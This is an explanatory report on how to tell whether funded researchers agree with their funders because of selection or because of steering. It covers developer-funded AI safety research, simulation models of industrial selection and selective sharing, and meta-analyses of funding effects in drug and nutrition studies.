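# Selection versus steering as explanations of agreement between funders and the researchers they fund

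## Why agreement between funder and researcher has more than one explanation

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm. It includes alignment, which means getting a system to act as its makers intend, as well as tests of what a model could do in the wrong hands and studies of how it affects its users. Developers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this work themselves and also pay outsiders to do it. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring by OpenAI staff, and requires each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Anthropic runs a similar programme,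 and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes both as part of a wider trend among developers.

Some of the money goes through shared funds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies pay for the AI Safety Fund, which totals over $10 million (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The Forum, an industry body that those four companies helped found, has run the fund since the first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it would close (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The fund totals about £27 million, and its first awards went to 60 projects in 8 countries (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and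 Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). In June 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a call of up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting AI systems (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026).

Suppose a developer funds a researcher who then reports that the developer's safeguards hold up well. A reader who knows about the funding may trust the report less, for either of two reasons. The developer may have chosen the researcher because he or she already thought well of its methods, or the funding may have influenced the conclusion.

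The pattern behind the suspicion has a name. The funding effect is the observed tendency of funded research to favour its funder more than other research on the subject does, whatever the cause. Hicks (2013), in *The Funding Effect*, likewise treats it as a correlation, between findings and the financial interests of whoever paid, and stresses that it need not involve fabrication or bad behaviour by anyone. In medicine, manufacturer-funded studies routinely report that products work better, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out. (A drug trial has a standard question and a standard outcome. Most AI safety research has neither, so nobody should carry the medical figures over.)

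Agreement between a funder and a researcher could come from selection, steering or both. Selection means the funder supports researchers whose views or methods would have produced favourable findings without its money. Steering means the funding leads a researcher to conclusions he or she would not otherwise have reached. Both can affect the same person. For example, a developer might pick someone who already tends to agree with it, and the grant might then push that person further.

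Expert witnesses in court present an unusually clear case of the problem. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe field studies in which opposing experts assessed the same sexual offenders with the same risk instruments and tended to give scores that suited the side that had hired them. Attorneys may choose experts whose attitudes already favour their side, which Murrie and Boccaccini call a selection effect, or experts may form favourable opinions once a side has retained them and promised to pay, which they call an allegiance effect and this report calls steering. Murrie and Boccaccini think that only a true experiment can tell the two apart. An expert witness knows exactly which conclusion the paying side wants, whereas a researcher with a safety grant from a developer may have only a rough idea. Sometimes even outsiders cannot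 tell which finding would favour the developer, since evidence that a model is dangerously capable might hurt its sales or advertise its power.

### Agreement that nobody need worry about

Funder and researcher may agree because both are right. If a monitoring tool catches most misbehaviour, the developer will have seen this in its own tests, and an honest outside researcher will see it too.

The truth of a claim can explain why a funder and a researcher agree on it, but it does not by itself explain a funding effect, in which funded researchers report the claim more often than unfunded ones. If the fact were plain to everyone, both groups would report it equally often. For the groups to differ, funded researchers must be better placed to see the truth or must be looking at something different.

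Funded researchers may be better placed to find the right answer because the funder picked for quality. Help Net Security lists the selection criteria for OpenAI's fellowship as research ability, technical judgment and execution capacity. If able researchers get the right answer more often, and that answer suits OpenAI, a panel that cares only about ability will still choose fellows who agree with the company. Money can also improve the work directly. A researcher who can afford to test a large model may drop a conclusion drawn from small ones. That counts as steering by the definition above, since the conclusion would have been different without the grant, but the change is an improvement.

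Funded researchers may also be studying different things from other researchers. Hicks takes two examples from Sheldon Krimsky's work on drug trials. A company screens its compounds for years before a clinical trial and drops many of the weak and dangerous ones, so the drugs in company trials could be better than average. And a new drug that closely resembles an old one may be tested for slightly different outcomes in slightly different patients, for whom it really does work better. Something similar would happen in AI if a developer let outsiders study only the safeguards that had passed its internal tests. The parallel is loose because many safety grants concern general methods or risks rather than a particular product.

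Hicks contrasts these with six mechanisms that the philosopher Kevin Elliott finds more worrying. They involve which questions, metrics and research strategies researchers choose, what they disseminate, what language they use and which applications they develop. Each could result from selection or steering. For example, a researcher who sets a strict threshold for statistical significance when testing for harm will tend to find that products are harmless. His published paper would look the same whether a company funded him because he had always used a strict threshold, which is selection, or he made the threshold stricter after he was funded, which is steering.

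### Splitting the gap in two

Statisticians have a notation for this kind of problem. Let Y be a researcher's finding on some question, equal to 1 if it favours the funder and 0 if it does not. Every researcher has two potential findings, Y1 with the funder's money and Y0 without it. Let F=1 if the researcher has the funding and F=0 if not. E[ ] stands for an average, so E[Y1 | F=1] is the share of funded researchers whose findings favour the funder.

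The observed gap is E[Y1 | F=1] − E[Y0 | F=0]. Subtract and add the same quantity, E[Y0 | F=1], and the gap splits into two parts:

E[Y1 | F=1] − E[Y0 | F=0] = E[Y1 − Y0 | F=1] + (E[Y0 | F=1] − E[Y0 | F=0])

The first term on the right is steering, the difference between what the funded researchers found and what they would have found without the money. The bracketed term is selection, the difference that would have existed between the findings of the funded and unfunded researchers without any funding.

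Both terms contain E[Y0 | F=1], the average finding that funded researchers would have reached without the grant. Nobody can observe this quantity, because these researchers did take the money. A thousand more funded studies would give a very precise estimate of E[Y1 | F=1] but leave the split between selection and steering as uncertain as before. Every attempt to separate the two therefore has to substitute something for the missing number, such as the researchers' earlier work or the findings of similar people, and is only as good as that substitute. Random assignment works because, when chance decides who gets the money, funded and unfunded researchers have the same Y0 on average, so the selection term is zero. This is why Murrie and Boccaccini ask for a true experiment.

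### One hundred researchers

We can learn little from the gap alone, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 researchers study whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Fifty are friendly to the developer's approach and report favourably with probability 0.8. The other fifty are sceptics and report favourably with probability 0.2. The developer can fund 20 researchers.

In case A, the funder picks 18 friendly researchers and 2 sceptics, and changes nobody's mind. The expected number of favourable findings among the funded is 18 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 14.8 out of 20, or 74%. Among the 32 friendly researchers and 48 sceptics without funding, it is 35.2 out of 80, or 44%. The 30-point gap is due entirely to selection.

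In case B the developer picks 10 researchers of each kind, and the money raises the 10 sceptics' chance of reporting a favourable finding to 0.8. As a result, 80% of funded findings are favourable. The unfunded group contains 40 researchers of each kind, and 50% of its findings are favourable. The gap is again 30 points, but this time all of it is due to steering, because without the money 50% of the funded group's findings would also have been favourable.

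Someone who saw only the gap could not tell these worlds apart. Case A does need a developer with plenty of applicants to choose from, but developers do have plenty. OpenAI had more than 1,000 applications for a programme worth up to $2 million, and a panel of its own researchers and experts did the judging, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). With that many candidates a funder could fill its list with people who agree with it and never have to persuade anyone. (Whether OpenAI's panel did anything of the kind is another matter. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it did.)

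The two causes also interact. If the pressure of case B, which lifts any sceptic to 0.8, were applied to the 20 researchers of case A, the favourable share would rise from 74% to 80%. The steering term would be only 6 points, compared with 30 in case B, because only two of the 20 are sceptics. A study that finds little steering among a developer's friendly grantees is therefore weak evidence that the developer's money would not sway a sceptic.

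### Four processes that blur the line

The two cases are simple because the developer chooses once, at the start, and everybody publishes. Real programmes are more complicated. The $5 million scheme in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) is a useful example because OpenAI published its rules in some detail. The rules show where a process could have operated, but they are not evidence that it did.

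Self-selection happens when researchers who disagree with a funder do not apply to it or decline its money. OpenAI's review criteria for the teen grants include whether a project can produce trustworthy findings regardless of whether they favour providers of AI products. Suppose the panel applies that criterion perfectly. It can still choose only among those who applied, and if the harshest critics stayed away, the grantees will be friendlier than the field. In the formula this falls inside the selection bracket, though the funder selected nobody for their views. (It could also run the other way, if critics are especially keen to get hold of the credits and the models.)

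Anticipatory adjustment, in which researchers change their questions or claims before applying to improve their chances, is harder to classify as selection or steering. Applicants can use funders' stated preferences as a guide. OpenAI announced that it may prefer teen research that involves ChatGPT and that it will consider how well a project complements its internal research agenda. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits and lists directions the company finds promising, though the company calls the list intentionally non-exhaustive and says that negative results on one topic would also be useful. Some guidance of this sort is unavoidable, and applicants who follow it may change only their topic, not their conclusions. But if a sceptic softens her claims to win a grant, she will already seem sympathetic when the developer first sees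 her work, and comparing her work just before and just after the grant will show no change. Her agreement will then look like the result of selection, even though the prospect of funding steered her.

The phrase "without funding" is ambiguous. If it means "had this application failed", the Y0 of a researcher who adjusted in the hope of money already includes that change, which then counts as selection. If it means "had the developer offered no money to anyone", the change counts as steering, as it should. The choice of meaning can make a large difference. Suppose all fifty sceptics raise their rate of favourable findings to 80% in the hope of money, and twenty researchers get some. Funded and unfunded researchers now both report favourably 80% of the time, so the gap between them is zero, even though the favourable share of all findings has risen from 50% to 80%.

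The order of events can rule out some explanations. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its gift to the Alignment Project does not influence the existing selection process and only increases the number of already-vetted projects that can go ahead. If so, applicants in that round could hardly have written their proposals with OpenAI's gift in mind, though they may have thought of other company backers or a future job. Applicants to the second round, which the government planned to open in the summer of 2026, could know who the funders were.

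Selective renewal, in which a funder continues grants whose findings suit it and ends the others, can also produce agreement. In the example of the hundred researchers, suppose the developer first funds 10 friendly researchers and 10 sceptics and puts no pressure on anyone. After the first study it renews only those who reported favourably, on average 8 of the friendly and 2 of the sceptics. In the second round 68% of funded findings are favourable, against 48% of the rest. If the developer renews the same way once more, the funded share rises to about 76%. It has neither asked about anyone's views nor changed them. If the researchers expect this rule, however, they have a reason to tilt their findings in the developer's favour, and selective renewal becomes a source of steering as well. OpenAI has announced no renewals of its teen grants, but it does require an interim update in early 2027,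 with early findings where appropriate, which it says it needs to check on progress. Any funder with such a requirement knows which way a study is heading well before it has to decide on a second grant.

Result filtering, in which favourable results are published or promoted and unfavourable ones are not, can produce agreement even when funding changes nobody's views and the funder does not favour friendly researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe companies filtering their own research through internal review before publication, and add that industries have a history of seeking out and promoting favourable work by independent academics. In case C, the developer picks 10 grantees of each kind and changes nobody's views, but three out of four of its grantees' unfavourable findings go unpublished. The 20 studies yield on average 10 favourable findings, all published, and 10 unfavourable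 ones, of which 2.5 are published. So 80% of the published funded findings are favourable, compared with 50% of the unfunded ones. This is the same 30-point gap as in the previous two cases, but here steering and selection are both zero. The formula does not account for filtering because it assumes that every finding is published.

Publication terms therefore matter, and they vary. OpenAI strongly encourages its teen grantees to publish but does not require it, though all of them must give the company a final report. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* describes a charter that the company signed in November 2026 along with a $2 million pledge. Under the charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and negative or inconclusive results will also be made public. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a similar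 concern among researchers, that developers could influence independent reviews of their models through publication restrictions and control over access. Under the arrangement it describes, METR, a nonprofit, may publish its assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

### What happens to the record as a whole

A policymaker who wants to know whether the safeguards are adequate cares more about the whole body of research than about how funded findings compare with unfunded ones. Selection and steering affect that body of research differently.

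Before any funding, half of the hundred researchers' findings are favourable. If each researcher produces one study, the share in case A is still 50%, with 14.8 favourable findings from funded researchers and 35.2 from unfunded ones. The developer has funded 20 studies that would have had the same results without its money. In case B the share rises to 56%, because six findings that would have been unfavourable are now favourable.

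That changes if funding lets researchers produce more studies. If each funded researcher produces three studies and each unfunded researcher produces one, there are 140 studies in total. Of these, 79.6 (about 57%) are favourable in case A and 88 (about 63%) in case B.

| Case | Funded findings favourable | Unfunded findings favourable | Steering | Selection | All findings, equal output | All findings, funded output tripled |
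|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: picks friends, changes nobody | 74% | 44% | 0 | 30 points | 50% | 57% |
| B: picks evenly, moves sceptics | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 0 | 56% | 63% |
| C: picks evenly, buries bad news | 80% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 54% | 60% |

Selection, then, biases the record only when money buys extra output or influence. Steering does so in any case. (Bias is the right word only if the favourable finding is no likelier to be true than the friendly researchers' starting share implies. If they are friendly because they are competent, the move from 50% to 57% is an improvement.)

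For developer-funded safety research, the condition about output is plausible because the money is meant to produce extra output. Campus Technology reports that OpenAI wants its fellowship to expand the number of people working on technical safety problems, and OpenAI describes its Alignment Project gift as a way to fund more projects. How much of the output is extra depends on what the grantees would otherwise have done. If a grantee would have won a public grant for the same study, the study itself is not extra output, but the public money is then free for somebody else, who may be a sceptic.

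Influence affects the calculation just as output does. If readers give a funded study three times the weight of an unfunded one, because it appears in a better journal or its author is better known, case A again comes out at about 57%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a feedback loop between funding, publishing and career advancement, through which funded scientists rise to prestigious positions and their perspectives and practices gain prominence. Some become editors and reviewers, who help decide what others publish. Holman and Bruner's central claim in *Experimentation by industrial selection* is that all of this can happen while every individual remains honest.

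## Models in which selection biases a field without changing anyone's mind

Holman and Bruner call it industrial selection when companies bias a field by funding researchers whose methods already favour their products. Their main example is a class of heart drugs.

Most heart attacks began with an arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat, so cardiologists hoped that drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would also prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs in common use sometimes made arrhythmias worse and could endanger patients. He thought the vast majority of people with arrhythmias needed no treatment. His group graded patients by risk, treated only the high-risk ones and judged a drug by whether patients died.

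Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were keener on the drugs. They judged a drug by whether it reduced arrhythmias, a surrogate endpoint that is convenient to measure and stands in for the outcome patients care about. A trial of arrhythmia suppression took days or weeks and cost far less than a survival trial, which took years.

Drug companies looking for academic partners went to Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate arrhythmia drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. One speaker argued that measuring whether the drugs prevented cardiac deaths was unreasonably expensive, another argued that Lown's grading system was unsuitable for research, and Morganroth explained how to analyse arrhythmia data. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present. During the early 1980s, arrhythmia suppression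 became the default measure, even among researchers with no industry money. Researchers in Morganroth's camp published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels.

Then, in 1989, the randomised Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that the drugs did not prevent heart attacks and greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate from T. Moore's 1995 history of the episode that the drugs had caused tens of thousands, possibly hundreds of thousands, of deaths.

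Holman and Bruner think that industry money changing researchers' conclusions was not the main cause of the bias. Morganroth advocated the same research methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. Winkle also took industry money at first, but he found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs much more rigorously. According to Moore, the companies cancelled his contracts, which is an example of selective renewal. Many industry-funded researchers also took leading roles in the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers.

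All this fits selection well, but it does not rule out steering. Morganroth's unchanged views are weaker evidence against steering than they appear, because funding can also keep a researcher from changing his mind. Winkle changed his mind as evidence came in, and nobody knows whether Morganroth would have done the same without funding. Winkle's colleagues may also have learned from his cancelled contracts that they could lose funding over an unwelcome finding.

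### Twenty honest researchers

Holman and Bruner expected readers to suspect that the funding had influenced the cardiologists unconsciously, so they built a simulation in which funding cannot influence researchers' judgment. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which researchers choose between two treatments and learn from the results. In their version, withholding the drug succeeds with probability 0.5 and giving it succeeds with probability 0.45. The researchers do not know that patients do better without the drug.

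There are 20 researchers, all Bayesians, meaning that they hold degrees of belief and revise them by the rules of probability as data arrive. A round goes as follows:

1. Each researcher uses the option that he or she currently thinks better, in as many trials as his or her output allows. Output without industry money is a random number between 50 and 100 trials a round.
2. Each researcher counts successes by a personal method, which may flatter one option or the other. The simulation draws each person's success rate for each option from a normal distribution centred on the true rate, with variance σ². The larger σ² is, the more diverse the methods.
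3. Everyone updates on their own results and on those of the colleagues they are connected to.
4. With probability 0.02, one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives with random beliefs and random output. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. The chance of copying researcher k is k's output divided by the total output of the possible teachers.

A method can favor the drug without being careless or dishonest. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) gives an example from chemistry, in which a team reported a reaction that other groups could not reproduce. The team's reagent contained traces of metal too small for the team to notice, and these affected the result.

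The company's only rule is to fund researcher i if that researcher's measured success rate for the drug exceeds the true rate by more than a threshold T. The funding adds F trials to the researcher's output each round but does not change the researcher's method or response to evidence.

Suppose the standard deviation σ is 0.05 and T is 0.03, one of the values Holman and Bruner used. The company then funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 0.48, about 27% of researchers, or five or six out of 20. It does not require its grantees to find that the drug works, since 0.48 is below the 0.5 success rate for withholding treatment. But some methods reverse the true order and make the drug look better than no drug. About 57% of the researchers who qualify for funding have such a method, against 12% of the rest.

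Suppose that five of the 20 researchers each receive funding for F extra trials, and that researchers would average 75 trials each without funding. Those five run 25% of all trials when F = 0, about 30% when F = 20, and about 44% when F = 100. These percentages are also roughly the chances that a newcomer learns a funded researcher's method. A newcomer who learns that method will also qualify for funding, so the advantage compounds.

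In the simulations, even low values of F and T made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and higher values of F reduced the likelihood further. Greater diversity of methods also reduced it, even without industry money. At moderate levels of diversity, many unfunded communities ended up with everyone giving the drug, because some researchers' methods favoured it by chance, their data misled their colleagues, and newcomers inherited their methods. A wrong consensus in a diverse field is therefore not in itself evidence of industrial selection. The company's effect is the additional error when F is above zero.

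With no diversity, industrial selection cannot occur because everyone measures the drug's success rate as 0.45, nobody passes the threshold, and the company has no one to fund. These patterns held whether the researchers were densely or sparsely connected.

Some researchers in the model do change their minds as they update on one another's trials, but they respond only to evidence. One important simplification is that nobody discounts a colleague's data because of how the colleague collected them. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner note that in an earlier model by Holman and Bruner, scientists could ignore results that looked too improbable, and that those scientists did better when studies were large.

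Industrial selection becomes harder to detect from a funding effect as the favoured method spreads, because unfunded researchers adopt it too and the gap between funded and unfunded findings shrinks. In cardiology, both groups were using arrhythmia suppression by 1986, so a comparison at that point could have found little difference between them.

### Public money that follows output

Holman and Bruner added a public funder with no stake in the answer to balance the company, and gave it two alternative policies. Under the first, which they call meritocratic, it supports anyone whose output exceeds 75 trials a round, including trials paid for by industry. Under the second, selective policy, it applies the same threshold but doesn't count industry-funded trials.

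Researchers' output is spread evenly between 50 and 100, so half of them pass without industry money. A company grant adds 20 trials, which lets anyone with an output of 55 or more pass, or 90% of grantees. Under the first policy, the public funder supports 90% of the researchers the company funds and 50% of the others, without favouring any method. Under the second policy, it supports half of each group.

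The meritocratic funder made the community less reliable, while the selective one made it significantly more reliable by increasing the output of researchers whom the company had passed over. In the real case, Holman and Bruner report from Moore's history that many of the industry-funded cardiologists also had grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research. We would expect this from the model, but the existence of those grants does not by itself show that they did any harm.

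The selective policy needs information that a real funder may not have. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto ask how an agency could reliably identify industry-funded work when disclosures of financial interests are seriously flawed. In the simulation, merit is a count of trials, so industry-funded trials are easy to subtract. Even with perfect disclosure, a real funder would find it hard to subtract the students, invitations and reputation that a company grant had made possible.

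### A funder that has to find its friends

The same two critics object, more basically, that the company in Holman and Bruner's simulation knows every researcher's success rate in advance. No real sponsor knows this, and neither do the researchers. Industrial selection may work in the simulation only because of this assumption.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto tested this by simulating a company that learns by trial and error which scientists to fund. The simulation has 100 scientists and a true hypothesis that the company wants them to reject. Each scientist's chance of confirming the hypothesis is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.55. The company uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running score for each possible choice and raises or lowers it according to the results. The company starts with no information about the scientists and learns only about those it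 funds, becoming more likely to fund them again if their results suit it. It makes half of its choices at random, because committing too early would leave it stuck with scientists whose results had suited it by luck.

In the model, a company can bias a field without knowing anyone's views if it can watch results and choose whom to keep funding. When the company was the only source of money, scientists quickly moved away from the true hypothesis. With enough diversity of methods, the company could bring about a consensus on the false one.

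In another version of the model, a funder chose scientists at random. On its own, this funder generally led the community to the truth, though less reliably as methods became more diverse. Alongside the company, it delayed the bias, and the company needed a more diverse community to win. In some runs with both, the scientists still had not fully agreed on the truth after 400 rounds.

Their model addresses the objection about knowledge but has its own peculiarities. Only funded experiments count as evidence, so a company that is the sole funder controls everything the community learns, which makes the mixed case more realistic. The learning rate is 1.05, which is odd because a rate above 1 overshoots every correction. They report that the rate seems to affect only how long the model takes to converge, and they call for more exploration of the parameters. They also did not simulate a merit-based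 funder, so their suggestion that random allocation might work better than merit rests on comparing their simulation with Holman and Bruner's, which differs in many other ways. They ask for further modelling before anyone commits to that suggestion.

### Misleading the public without funding anyone

In the models so far, the company has to pay for research. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, describe a cheaper method, which they call selective sharing. In 1954, for example, the US tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others.

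In one model, honest scientists compare an established treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. Policymakers do no research and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse. The propagandist doesn't fund anyone, fabricate results or have any contact with the scientists. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

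Small studies often come out wrong by chance, which gives a propagandist misleading results to pass on. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and a scientist tries it on ten patients, there is a 26% chance of a misleading result, meaning fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists who each run such a study will produce about five misleading results a round. A policymaker who listens to two of the scientists hears their two results and about five misleading ones from the propagandist. With 100 patients per study, the chance of a misleading result falls to 13%, and with 1,000 it falls below 0.1%, so the propagandist has almost nothing to send.

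In Weatherall and colleagues' account of the average outcome, each round multiplies the policymaker's belief in the better treatment by a factor above 1 from the scientists and a factor below 1 from the propagandist. If the product is below 1, the policymaker drifts towards the false view, and a longer scientific debate only helps the propagandist. If it is above 1, the propagandist can only slow the policymaker's move towards the true view. Policymakers do better when they consult more scientists. But if each policymaker consults a fixed number, adding scientists to the field often makes policymakers' beliefs less accurate, because the extra studies give the propagandist more chance results in favour of the worse treatment to publicise.

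Another model includes a propagandist who runs experiments and publishes only the convenient ones, which is result filtering. The best tactic was to make each experiment as small as possible. If a treatment fails in 45% of patients, 1,000 studies of one patient each would yield about 450 failures, and the propagandist could publish only those. Selective sharing was still often more effective, especially in large fields with hard questions, and it costs much less. A company could also combine selective sharing with industrial selection, by funding the methods that tend to favour the company and then publicising the results.

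Selective reporting can slow policymakers' learning even without bad intentions. In one version of the model, a journalist replaced the propagandist and reported one result for each side every round. Policymakers never learned the truth faster from the journalist than from two results picked at random, and they often learned it much more slowly.

In selective sharing, no scientist takes the company's money, so the funding effect, selection and steering are all zero. A reader who checked every paper for conflicts of interest would find none, but the sample of papers that reached him could still badly mislead him.

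Later models extend the idea from selecting results to selecting questions. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, start from Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise and weight, which could be accurate and still mislead. Suppose either sugary drinks or inactivity would be enough to explain a rise in obesity, and that before looking at obesity rates we give each an independent 50% chance of being at work. Learning that obesity has risen raises the probability that drinks are at work to two thirds. If a good study then establishes that inactivity is at work, the probability for drinks falls back to one half. The study and the reasoning are both correct, but if drinks are also a cause, the reader has moved away from the truth because the company chose which of the two causes to study. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, models scientists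 who exchange arguments across a network. Industry can influence them by directing research towards experiments that are likely to reveal little, or by filtering private research so that only misleading signals come out. Schöppl concludes that industry influence remains a plausible threat even under highly optimistic assumptions.

### From a possible mechanism to AI safety

Holman and Bruner's simulations show that selection alone can bias a field. They refute the argument that company money cannot have distorted a field if its researchers are honest. But they are not evidence that selection biased any particular field. One could write an equally simple simulation in which the company picks researchers at random and its money nudges their methods in its favour. Newcomers would copy the altered methods, and steering could lead the field to the same wrong consensus.

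Weatherall and colleagues claim somewhat more for their own model, which they regard as realistic enough to describe processes that could occur. They combine it with historical evidence that the tobacco industry used the strategies they model, but accept that modelling alone could not establish that those strategies worked. A similar case about AI safety would need comparable historical evidence, along with measurements of how much methods differ, how strongly developers prefer some of them, and how much extra output developers' money buys.

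Industrial selection requires diverse methods, a system that rewards merit, and a funder that can choose whom to support. AI safety research plausibly has all three. The model's more detailed assumptions fit the field less well, and some of the mismatches would make the selection effect weaker than the model predicts, while others would make it stronger.

In Holman and Bruner's simulation an unfunded researcher can always run at least 50 trials. In technology research, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, companies generate and control the data that outsiders need. They also employ large internal teams that have bigger budgets than the best-funded academic laboratories and no obligation to share what they find. A safety researcher who needs access to a developer's unreleased model may be unable to run a single trial without the developer's agreement. Here the simulation probably understates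 the power of a company. It also draws a clean line between the company and the scientists, whereas *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes academic AI research as deeply entangled with industry. (Neither work is about safety research in particular.)

Other features of the model exaggerate the danger. The drug makers all gained from a quick, cheap endpoint, so the model can treat them as one funder. AI developers share an interest in some conclusions, such as that their general approach to safety is workable, but each might gladly fund a study that found flaws in a rival's safeguards. Philanthropies and governments also fund safety research, and some of them may prefer the sceptics. A second funder with opposite preferences would draw newcomers in the other direction.

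The simulated community also stays at 20 people, with one replaced every 50 rounds on average. In a fast-growing field, newcomers make up a larger share of researchers, so those productive enough to train them could change the mix of methods much faster.

The assumption that everyone is measuring the same fixed quantity may be the worst fit for AI safety. A drug stays the same from one trial to the next, but an AI developer can replace its model before anyone has repeated a study of the old one. Safety researchers also often measure surrogate endpoints, such as a model's score on a set of test questions, instead of the harm they want to prevent. Cardiology eventually corrected its mistake by counting deaths in CAST. Researchers can do something comparable for some AI risks by counting how often attackers get past a safeguard in actual use. Nobody can yet run an equivalent of CAST for claims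 about the behavior of much more capable future systems, so a consensus biased by selection could last a good deal longer.

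## Comparing funded and unfunded studies of the same question

The simplest way to look for a funding effect is to collect studies on a subject, group them by who paid for them, and count how many in each group favour the funder. In 2003 Joel Lexchin, a health policy researcher in Toronto, and three colleagues pooled 18 such comparisons of drug research. They found an odds ratio of 4.05 (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51) for outcomes that favoured the sponsor. Another review, *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, pooled eight articles covering 1,140 studies and found an odds ratio of 3.60.

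The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If half of the independent studies favour a drug, the odds of a favourable result among them are 1. With an odds ratio of 4.05, the odds among company-funded studies are about 4, so about 80% of them favour the drug.

This kind of odds ratio cannot distinguish selection from steering. In the example of the hundred researchers, it is 4.0 under either pure steering or pure result filtering and 3.6 under pure selection. Both values are well inside the interval that Lexchin and colleagues reported.

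Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, last updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017, drawing on 75 papers about drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. These figures are risk ratios, which divide one share by the other, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier odds ratio of 4.05. If 70% of independent studies were favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 would put the company-funded share at 90%, and dividing 90 by 70 gives a risk ratio of 1.29.

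Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the gap between industry-funded and other studies. None of the 13 studies of research quality that Lexchin and colleagues reviewed found industry-funded work to be worse. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference on most of the standard checks for bias, and industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and assessors from knowing who got which treatment). However, the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83 across six papers). Some of the gap therefore seems to arise when authors interpret their data. That is compatible with steering, but an author who was already enthusiastic about the drug might have written the same generous conclusion without the funding.

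The figure is much larger in nutrition. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, examined 500 studies of meat and health published between 2014 and 2023, of which 78 reported industry involvement. The odds ratio for a favourable conclusion was 16.4 (7.5 to 35.8). Their abstract, as reproduced by TABLE, overstates this result by calling the industry-linked studies 16 times more likely to be favourable. If 10% of independent studies were favourable, an odds ratio of 16.4 would mean that about 65% of industry-linked studies were, which is 6.5 times the share.

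Meat may also be an extreme case. An earlier meta-analysis, *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, found a statistically non-significant difference in the same direction, and a study by Rao reported only 3.2% more positive findings in industry-funded food research, according to *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research*.

The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026), in *Study Finds Meat Industry Funding Strongly Influences Nutrition Research Outcomes*, explains the meat result by saying food companies are unlikely to sponsor research that might find their products harmful. This is close to selection, though the company may be choosing which question to fund as much as which researcher. She may well be right, but we can't tell from the odds ratio, which would be just as large if she were wrong.

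The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) describes an earlier study of researchers' opinions about drugs and their ties to drug companies. Stelfox and colleagues, who ran the study, could not establish whether the money or the opinions came first. But they found that researchers with ties to makers of competing products were also less critical of the drugs than researchers with no industry ties. If money simply made researchers favour whoever paid them, those with ties to a rival should have been more critical. A general sympathy with drug companies fits better, although the sympathy could have come before the money or grown out of it.

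Raw comparisons are also weak because funded and unfunded studies often ask different questions. Lexchin and colleagues mention research in which the company marketing fluconazole, an antifungal drug, compared it with oral amphotericin B, which the body absorbs poorly. Even a researcher hostile to the company would probably have found that fluconazole worked better.

One remedy is to look only at studies that compare two companies' drugs and check whether the result depends on which company paid. The 2012 edition of the Cochrane review did this with a small set of papers. Seehusen and Koren (2013), in *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, report that results favoured the drug under test 4.64 times as often when its own maker sponsored the study as when the maker of the comparison drug did (2.08 to 10.32). Conclusions favoured it 5.90 times as often. But this still pools studies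 of many different drugs, and each company could choose a comparison that it expected to favour its own drug.

### The same two drugs under different sponsors

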